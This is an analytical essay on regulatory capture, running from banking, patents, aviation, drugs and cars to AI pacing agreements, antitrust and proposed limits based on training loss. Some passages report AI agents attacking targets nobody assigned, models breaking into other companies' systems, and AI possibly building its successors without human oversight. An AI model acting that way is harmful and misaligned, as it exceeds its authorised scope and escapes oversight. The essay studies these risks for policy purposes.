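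Bank inspections offer the cleanest comparison. In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and apply the same rules. The law fixes the schedule, so neither group gets the weaker banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these cuts by raising ratings more often. More banks failed in the states whose examiners were most lenient.

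The state examiners' leniency shifted policy in the banks' favour, at some cost to the public, but nobody has shown that the banks caused it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap widened when local unemployment was high, which suggests that state officials were afraid of hurting the local economy. State officials also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of getting a job there.

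Hopes of a job seem to influence examiners at the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners approved significantly more applications from firms that later hired them. The study covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, and about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms, according to the patent attorneys Boult. To test whether the pattern arose because examiners and firms that think alike agree on patents and get on well at interviews, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other law firms near the one that eventually hired the examiner. Their summary for the Cato Institute explains that examiners were lenient towards those firms too, which makes sense if an examiner wants to live in a particular city and does not yet know who will offer a job there. The effect was weaker during recessions,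 when firms hired less. Other inventors also cited the resulting patents less often, a sign of lower quality.

Of these studies, this one has the strongest evidence on whether decisions moved away from the public interest. But even this study doesn't show what the industry intended, because an examiner can be lenient out of ambition without any encouragement from a law firm.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

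For decades the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let private engineers do part of its aircraft certification work. The FAA used to choose these engineers, and they reported to it. A 2005 rule let manufacturers choose and manage them. Boeing's unit started work in 2009 and grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

Competition from Airbus soon put Boeing in a hurry. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its most popular airliner that used much less fuel, and the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and instead put larger engines on its 737. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor on each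 flight.

Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the MCAS software, long enough to lose the aircraft. A House committee later found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result, and it found no evidence that they had told the agency. After that test, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and many FAA engineers did not know about the change. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and certified the plane in March 2017.

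In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. FAA analysts estimated that, without a repair, the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more.

People often cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a textbook case of capture. Aviation law makes the public interest clear enough by allowing the FAA to certify only safe aircraft, and the MAX's certification plainly fell short of that standard. Boeing and its trade groups had also lobbied for manufacturers to do more of the certification work. The cause is harder to establish, because Congress and the FAA had their own reasons for wanting to delegate it. The agency's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking all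 the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and a company can deceive an agency without having captured it.

The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash is more troubling, because by then the agency knew about the danger. But officials may have believed that a warning to pilots would be enough for a few months.

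If this was capture, it was the weak kind, because passengers still gained a great deal from the system despite its serious faults. American airlines went almost 16 years, until January 2025, without a major fatal crash. In 2020, Congress fixed some of the faults by requiring the FAA to approve the engineers manufacturers choose and making it illegal for managers to pressure them.

### Fees and deadlines in drug review

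The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets much of its money from the companies whose drugs it reviews. In the 1980s it often took more than two years to decide on a new drug, and people with AIDS protested that they were dying while they waited. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in return the FDA promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within a year (later ten months) and 90% of urgent ones within six months.

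The FDA used fees from drug companies to hire hundreds of reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to Congress's audit office. Today a company pays more than $4 million to submit a full application, and industry fees cover about two-thirds of what the FDA spends on regulating medicines. Every five years, the agency negotiates its next goals with the industry before Congress renews the law that authorizes the fees.

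A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the payment does not directly buy an approval. The deadlines could still affect the quality of the FDA's reviews. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were about 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate was very imprecise, and the data were compatible with any ratio between 1.3 and 28. The drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to receive the FDA's most serious type of warning.

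FDA officials replied that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records did not show a significant difference. The researchers corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a larger analysis, which again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards.

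The drugs that take reviewers right up to a deadline may be harder to assess, which could explain part of the pattern. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and those should have been harder still. Reviewers who are short of time may also set aside doubts that another month of work would have confirmed.

Faster reviews also helped patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But withdrawals account for only part of the harm. The economist Mary Olson found in the same year that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths.

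On balance, the case does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. The industry lobbied for speed and pays for it, so its intent and action are clear. But patients wanted speed too, and the best estimates suggest that the public gained overall. The deadlines matter more than the fees. If taxes funded the FDA entirely and the deadlines stayed the same, there would probably be the same rush.

### How car safety rules beat the car industry

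Moss and Carpenter point out that the growth of health, safety and environmental regulation since Stigler's time is hard to square with his theory that industries nearly always get the rules they want. Under that theory, the United States would have few expensive safety rules. Yet federal safety standards for cars have grown from almost none in the 1960s, when General Motors was the largest company in the world.

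In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book that blamed car manufacturers for designs that killed people. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his personal life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate committee on television. Within six months Congress had passed, with no votes against in either chamber, a law that gave the government power to set safety standards for every new car.

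The car industry fought airbag requirements. In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, but the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had not given adequate reasons for cancelling it. Congress later required airbags in all new cars by the late 1990s.

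Government researchers estimate that safety technology in vehicles saved more than 600,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Manufacturers introduced some of this technology before the law required it, so safety standards account for only part of that total.

Stigler's theory can explain much of this outcome if we consider who opposed the carmakers. Insurers paid for injuries, so they had as much reason as the manufacturers to hire lawyers and follow the details of a rule for years. The scandal over Nader made voters pay attention for a few months, which was long enough to pass a law. The courts then made it difficult for an administration friendlier to the carmakers to drop the airbag rule without good reasons. AI has also had public attention, but not the same pressure from insurers, many of whom have so far asked to exclude AI from their policies instead of demanding safer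 models.

### The evidence on AI

Researchers have begun to look for capture in AI policy, mostly by cataloguing the methods that companies use. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about American policy. The channels they mentioned most often were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
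|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by framing rules as a threat to innovation | 15 |
| Direct lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Control of information that officials need | 9 |
| Officials' respect for high-status people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly about corrosive capture, in which industry influence leads to weak rules or none. They were less concerned that capture would create barriers to newcomers, which is the main public accusation against Anthropic and OpenAI.

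Wei and colleagues define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, but do not specify which AI policies would count as bad outcomes, because people disagree about the goals of AI regulation. The interviews therefore offer informed opinion about how companies act, but do not establish that any policy changed or that a company's action caused the change.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for corporate capture in news coverage. They compiled 27 patterns of capture from earlier research and media reports, then searched for them in 100 articles from around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. Among the most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", the researchers' term for violations and disputed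 readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

The study gives good evidence that companies acted to influence policy and some evidence of what they wanted, but less evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. An executive who says a rule will slow innovation may be trying to mislead officials, or may be right. A company that breaks copyright law harms somebody but does not change the law. The count also depends on what journalists chose to report during unusually intense lobbying, so it cannot show how common these tactics are or how often they work. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* says the researchers cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

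Tran and colleagues tested one supposed way that companies capture rules, which is by flooding officials with technical material. If this were how companies won, their comments on AI policy should contain more of that material than other people's. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, and used language models to find every source the comments cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and more law.

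This is evidence against the idea that companies capture AI policy through written comments alone. But the study did not compare the comments with what agencies later decided, and Yackee and Yackee's results suggest that a business can get what it wants without citing the most sources. Companies can also ask for a meeting to discuss anything sensitive.

None of the three studies traces how and why a single AI rule changed between its first draft and its final form. New York's RAISE Act would be a good candidate, since the governor weakened it after industry lobbying. If the bill the legislature first passed represents the public interest, the case meets much of the standard. But the governor may have had other reasons, such as matching California's law. To settle the question, a researcher would need the drafts, the records of meetings in the governor's office, and some reason to think that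 the audits New York dropped would have made AI safer.

Illinois, by contrast, passed an audit law that OpenAI and Anthropic supported but Google's and Meta's trade groups opposed. This shows that the largest platform companies cannot always block a state law.

### What carries over to AI

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is more likely when innovation is fast, the industry knows much more than its regulator, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three conditions. The gap in expertise is probably the most serious, because it would make officials dependent on the companies even if nobody lobbied. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate when those firms know more. The FAA had 45 people to supervise 1,500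 at Boeing, and few governments could hire even 45 people who understand how to test a frontier model.

Boeing's experience also applies closely to AI developers that test their own models. Boeing employees who knew of a dangerous result had no clear duty to report it, and their careers depended on the company. An evaluator inside an AI laboratory would be in a similar position if the laboratory chose and paid them. Congress's reforms after the crashes suggest some protections, such as letting the government approve evaluators and punishing managers who pressure them. A duty to report every dangerous test result would more directly address what went wrong at Boeing.

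The patent study supports Karpf's concern about evaluators who hope for better-paid jobs at the laboratories they examine. But the bank study found no such effect among state examiners, so a government should check whether it occurs among AI evaluators before banning them from joining the laboratories. It could compare the ratings evaluators gave a laboratory's models before joining it with their colleagues' ratings of the same models.

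Before the 1990s, federal and state examiners could both inspect a bank in the same period. According to Agarwal and colleagues, supervision became more lenient overall when the examiners began to take turns, because the stricter one was absent half the time. If governments want several bodies to examine AI models, two evaluators who test the same model independently should be harder to capture than two who alternate.

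Drug review is most relevant to proposals that would require government approval before an AI model is released. AI companies want quick decisions, and a deadline would protect them from an agency that delays a model for months. It could also produce a rush of approvals in the last few days before the deadline. A government could reduce that danger by letting testers extend the deadline when they find something unexpected, and by publishing how long each review took.

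Stigler's central mechanism, in which an industry uses regulation to keep out new competitors, applies less well to AI so far. The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep a new airline out of the market, but no American agency licenses AI developers, and the state laws mostly require them to publish information. An approval system like the one Amodei proposes would create the kind of power Stigler expected industries to seek, so the danger that AI companies will capture entry rules lies mainly in the future. Ball observes that technology companies have often used existing rules to their advantage, so large firms may not need new ones to protect themselves.

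The AI industry is also more divided than the industries in Stigler's theory. Oil refiners all gained from import quotas, whereas developers of open-weight models and developers of closed models want opposite rules on publishing weights. When companies disagree, officials can get expert advice from more than one source, which makes it harder for a single company to mislead them. Having several sources helps much less when the whole industry would gain from a weaker rule.

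Other groups may also try to capture AI rules. Ball warns that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could press a regulator to protect them from competition by AI. A ban on AI medical advice, for example, might protect patients, doctors' incomes, or both. Carpenter and Moss allow for capture by interests other than the regulated industry, and proving it would require the same evidence.

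The biggest difference between AI and industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals is that failures of regulation would be harder to detect in AI. Officials count plane crashes and drug withdrawals, so researchers can eventually tell whether a rule has become too weak. If a captured AI regulator approved a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the decision would look sound 99% of the time. Researchers will therefore have to judge AI regulators largely by how they make decisions, including whether they ever refuse a model that a powerful company wants to release and whether their own experts agree with their decisions.

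## Whether rival firms can agree to slow down

Governments would have less to enforce if developers could agree among themselves to slow down. In 2026 the heads of the leading American laboratories said publicly that they wanted to. Their actions since then are the first real test of pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up.

### The calls for a slowdown

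On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the company thought a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought that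 stopping alone would only change which company was in front.

In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow development. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The letter shows that many of the people who build these models see rivalry as the obstacle to slowing down, but it required nothing of their employers.

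Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12 and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face breach, a group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

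His plan has three parts, which need progressively wider agreement:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check safety practices and report incidents | Each company separately |
| Democratic coordination | Developers in democracies set common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The companies, with government help |
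| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments | Governments, including China's |

Amodei also answered the objection that researchers would not know what to do with the extra time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have studied those dangers. Today's models do these things, and he believes that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's model also depends on researchers making good use of a delay.

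Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that the four had not yet shown they meant the same thing by "slow".

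Altman also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay was a bigger sacrifice than a message of support, but it did not cut OpenAI off from investors, and by the end of the month the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding.

### The White House and the lead over China

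ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that President Trump pushed back against the idea of a coordinated slowdown and that his administration did not want to lose America's lead over China. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

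Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would refuse to slow down alone, but so would one that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down and expected to be overtaken if it went first. The second company is in the position of a player in a stag hunt. A better test is whether a company offers terms its rivals could verify and keeps to them once the rivals accept.

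The argument about China is harder to answer, and Amodei accepts part of it. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Raschka measured that lead at 93 days in December, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. If those figures are roughly right, American companies acting alone could not gain the year or two that Amodei wants. Unreleased models may make the true lead longer, and Amodei would try to extend it with export controls on chips.

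Any longer slowdown would need China's cooperation. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weakest on verification, since inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images but cannot tell from outside what a data centre is training.

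### What competitors may not agree on

Even if four American companies settled on a pace for developing AI, their lawyers might tell them not to sign an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without hearing any justification.

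Agreements to limit output usually belong to the second group. If three cement makers agreed to shut their kilns for a month, a court would not consider whether the shutdown had made the air cleaner. Felstead argues that a joint pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

Shared safety tests are much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down. If OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, each still decides for itself what to sell and when, and customers may get safer products. The two companies did this in 2025, using only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have done so because they feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators.

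The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, its developer should stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models until someone found a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal contract between the companies would be the most reliable arrangement but would carry the most legal risk. As a middle option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. This would be easier to defend legally than a contract between the companies, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

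The features that make a pause more likely to work also make it harder to defend in court. Rivals will trust a pause only if they have made firm commitments, can inspect one another and can punish cheating. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies could reply that a catastrophe would hurt people who never bought their products, whereas the engineers were mostly claiming to protect clients from choosing cheap bids. But a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, and it may spend years in court before learning whether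 the argument succeeds.

### Existing routes and proposed exemptions

Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for some kinds of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets courts judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It would probably cover much shared safety research, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead describes several other routes:

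| Route | What it could protect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a specific plan by the Justice Department | Any arrangement the department approves of | States could still sue |
| New federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors, to replace those withdrawn in December 2024 | Shared tests, and perhaps some pauses | States could still sue |
| An exemption like the one for cybersecurity threats in a 2015 law | Sharing information about dangers | Would not cover a pause |
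| An amendment to the research act | Temporary limits on output tied to a specific danger | Congress has to pass it |
| A law that orders developers to stop at a set level of capability | A pause by every company it covers | Congress has to pass it |

The last route avoids the antitrust problem almost completely, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead, writing in June, considered it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

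Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to start work on safety. He was right about embedded evaluators, because a company can invite them in on its own. That reasoning does not apply to an agreed limit on speed, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would change a race the most.

### The fear of a cartel

An antitrust exemption could also help companies that have no interest in safety. Suppose three developers each spend $3 billion a quarter on research, mostly to keep up with one another. If they all agree to spend only $1 billion each, each keeps its customers and saves $2 billion a quarter. Customers wait longer for better models, and the price of existing ones falls more slowly. The companies save the same amount whether or not AI is dangerous, so no one can tell from the agreement alone why they made it.

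An agreement to slow down would benefit the leading company most, because holding every company to the same pace would help preserve its lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Hanley and Rao have a related suspicion, and called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Critics of an exemption would rather have a public authority set the limits. Congress could impose the pause that the companies want to negotiate, but the companies would not decide how long it lasted or which rivals it covered. This addresses concerns about a private cartel better than concerns about regulatory capture, since the leading developers would still try to shape the law.

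A narrow exemption could reduce the danger. Felstead, who opposes a general exemption for AI companies, would allow limits on output only for specific safety reasons, for a limited time and through a process that outsiders could review. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but does not claim that this would make an exemption harmless. A slowdown in research would leave more computing power for serving customers, which might lower prices, though customers would wait longer for better models.

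### The White House accord

On September 29 the government and the industry chose a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which avoided the question of speed. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) signed it. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

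Each signatory promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, does not require anyone to publish an audit, and does not limit how fast a company develops AI. It leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later.

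According to Basu, the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other companies' systems. If so, more internal controls might not have prevented the breach, because staff had already seen a danger and managers had overruled them. Outside layers such as an auditor or a board committee could have helped, but only if the warnings had reached them. The report also makes it less plausible that the breach was purely a technical surprise, although it does not show whether the executives feared falling behind a rival.

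### What the accord would do in Gan's model

Gan finds that the accord would leave the incentive to race intact. Each company would still choose how much of its computing power to devote to capability research, and arriving early would still improve its chance of winning the prize. A racing company would therefore be no more willing than before to accept another month of delay. Making the four layers law would not change this, because each company could still choose its own speed.

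Audits could still lower the risk by making companies do more safety work. Gan estimates how much this could achieve by setting the same share of computing for safety research at every company:

| Computing spent on safety | Computing racing firms spend on capability research | Probability of catastrophe, racing | Probability of catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
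| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

A fivefold increase in safety research therefore achieves about 31% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve with no increase. The accord does not require this increase, so 54% is closer to a best case than to a prediction. That figure also depends on the assumption that an unrestrained race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

The model may also be too pessimistic about how companies would respond. In the last row of the table, safety and capability research use all of a company's computing power and leave none for serving customers. Real companies need revenue from customers, so they probably could not speed up as much, and the extra safety work would then reduce the risk further than the table shows.

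### The case for the accord

The accord's defenders judge it more by whether people can trust the industry than by whether it slows anyone down. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "safety is how trust is earned". Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed too, but called the accord only "a start".

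An accord that sets no speed limit can still make a later limit easier to enforce, because enforcement requires knowing how fast each company is moving. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives some support to this view, since rivals in it can sustain pacing only if they notice quickly when one of them speeds up. But the evaluators would have to tell the other companies what they found, and the accord does not require that.

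The accord is also safer legally because it sets no speed limit. The signatories agreed on controls, not on output, so their agreement is closer to shared testing than to a pause. But Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that competitors meeting regularly to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Without a new law, a voluntary agreement that the companies could sign within three weeks of Amodei's essay was perhaps the most anyone could expect.

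### What the companies have done since September

Anthropic has started to keep its promise about evaluators. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

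That reason is plausible, and it shows how rivalry can make it harder to check whether companies are holding back. Readers of the report have to take METR's word for much of the argument, although METR obtained the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so Anthropic could not hide the removals. To agree on a slower pace, rivals need to know how fast Anthropic is moving but not how it does so, and evaluators could in principle publish its speed without revealing its methods.

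Anthropic also proposed three numbers to help outsiders judge its pace: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's current figures, which are a useful baseline because the company says it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

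Meanwhile, releases continued. Anthropic took the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI soon caught up with GPT-6.2 Astra. This broke no promises, because neither company had promised to release models more slowly.

The companies' internal work shows their pace better than their releases do, and in November they began to publish some data about it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen roughly seven times as fast since, by about 0.156 a year. The acceleration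 began in February, so a single trend line from then on cannot show whether OpenAI eased off in the autumn, though it does show the rapid progress that a slowdown would have to counteract.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included the company's loss curve. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, the charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and the November one is well ahead of Fable 5.2. Anthropic may be holding these models back out of caution, or may not have finished preparing them. Either way, it kept building stronger models after Amodei called for a slower pace.

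At the end of November, Amodei returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law requiring risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development more generally. He says Anthropic has already taken first steps towards following these principles by itself. But he also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas the company said in June that it would expect to pause if others did. The two positions are compatible, because the June statement also mentioned slowing down, but the emphasis has moved away from a pause.

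### A limit based on loss

The most specific proposal for a shared limit came from OpenAI's Pachocki. He suggested that developers commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach an agreed milestone. He expects important new capabilities when the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss kept falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, a developer would cross that range in about seven weeks, so the companies would have to agree on a limit well before anyone came near it.

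Firms that agreed to limit how low a model's loss could go would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and loss is usually an average over tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose one model reads a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another reads it as two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the second model's loss per token is half as large. Without a correction, Anthropic would appear much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

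Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could still build a very capable model and deliberately make it score badly, for example by preventing it from ever producing the letter Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Pre-training loss also doesn't measure what models learn later in training, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen and colleagues think that improvements in this later stage alone might produce an AI that outperforms human AI researchers.

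If researchers kept finding better training methods while training was limited, a company that broke the agreement, or a thief, could also apply all the unused improvements at once and take the lead. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods too. They still support Pachocki's proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one.

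A limit on the computing power used for training would be easier to measure but might restrict little. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, so a cap at that level would not have slowed their development.

### How outsiders could recognise restraint

The clearest sign that a developer is deliberately slowing down would be a fall in the computing power it uses for capability research. Outsiders would need to know the amount as well as the share of the company's total, because a company whose computing power doubles in six months, as Gan assumes, can cut the share from 50% to 25% and still do as much research as before. They would also need to know why the amount fell, since a shortage of chips can slow a company that didn't intend to slow down. The evidence would be stronger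 if evaluators confirmed that the company had chips available and used them for safety research or to serve customers.

Delayed releases are weaker evidence that companies are slowing down, because a company can keep a strong model from the public while using it to build the next one faster. A growing gap between its internal and public models might mean that the race was continuing out of public view. A real slowdown would require slower progress in the internal models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so evaluators may not be able to rely on test scores alone.

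A company's restraint is easiest to believe when it puts the company at a disadvantage. Suppose the companies agree on a limit and Anthropic reaches it first. If Anthropic stops there while OpenAI catches up, it gives up a lead that a company acting only for profit would keep. If Anthropic instead argues that the limit no longer accurately measures the danger, outsiders should be suspicious unless the evaluators had reached the same conclusion before the limit began to constrain Anthropic.

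Congress will give the companies another chance to show what they want. Amodei has asked for legal limits on the speed of AI development. His rivals could support these without antitrust risk, because companies may lobby together for a law even if it would restrict competition. If Altman, Musk and Hassabis meant what they wrote in September, they should be willing to endorse a specific limit in a bill, and their companies' lobbyists should not try to remove it.
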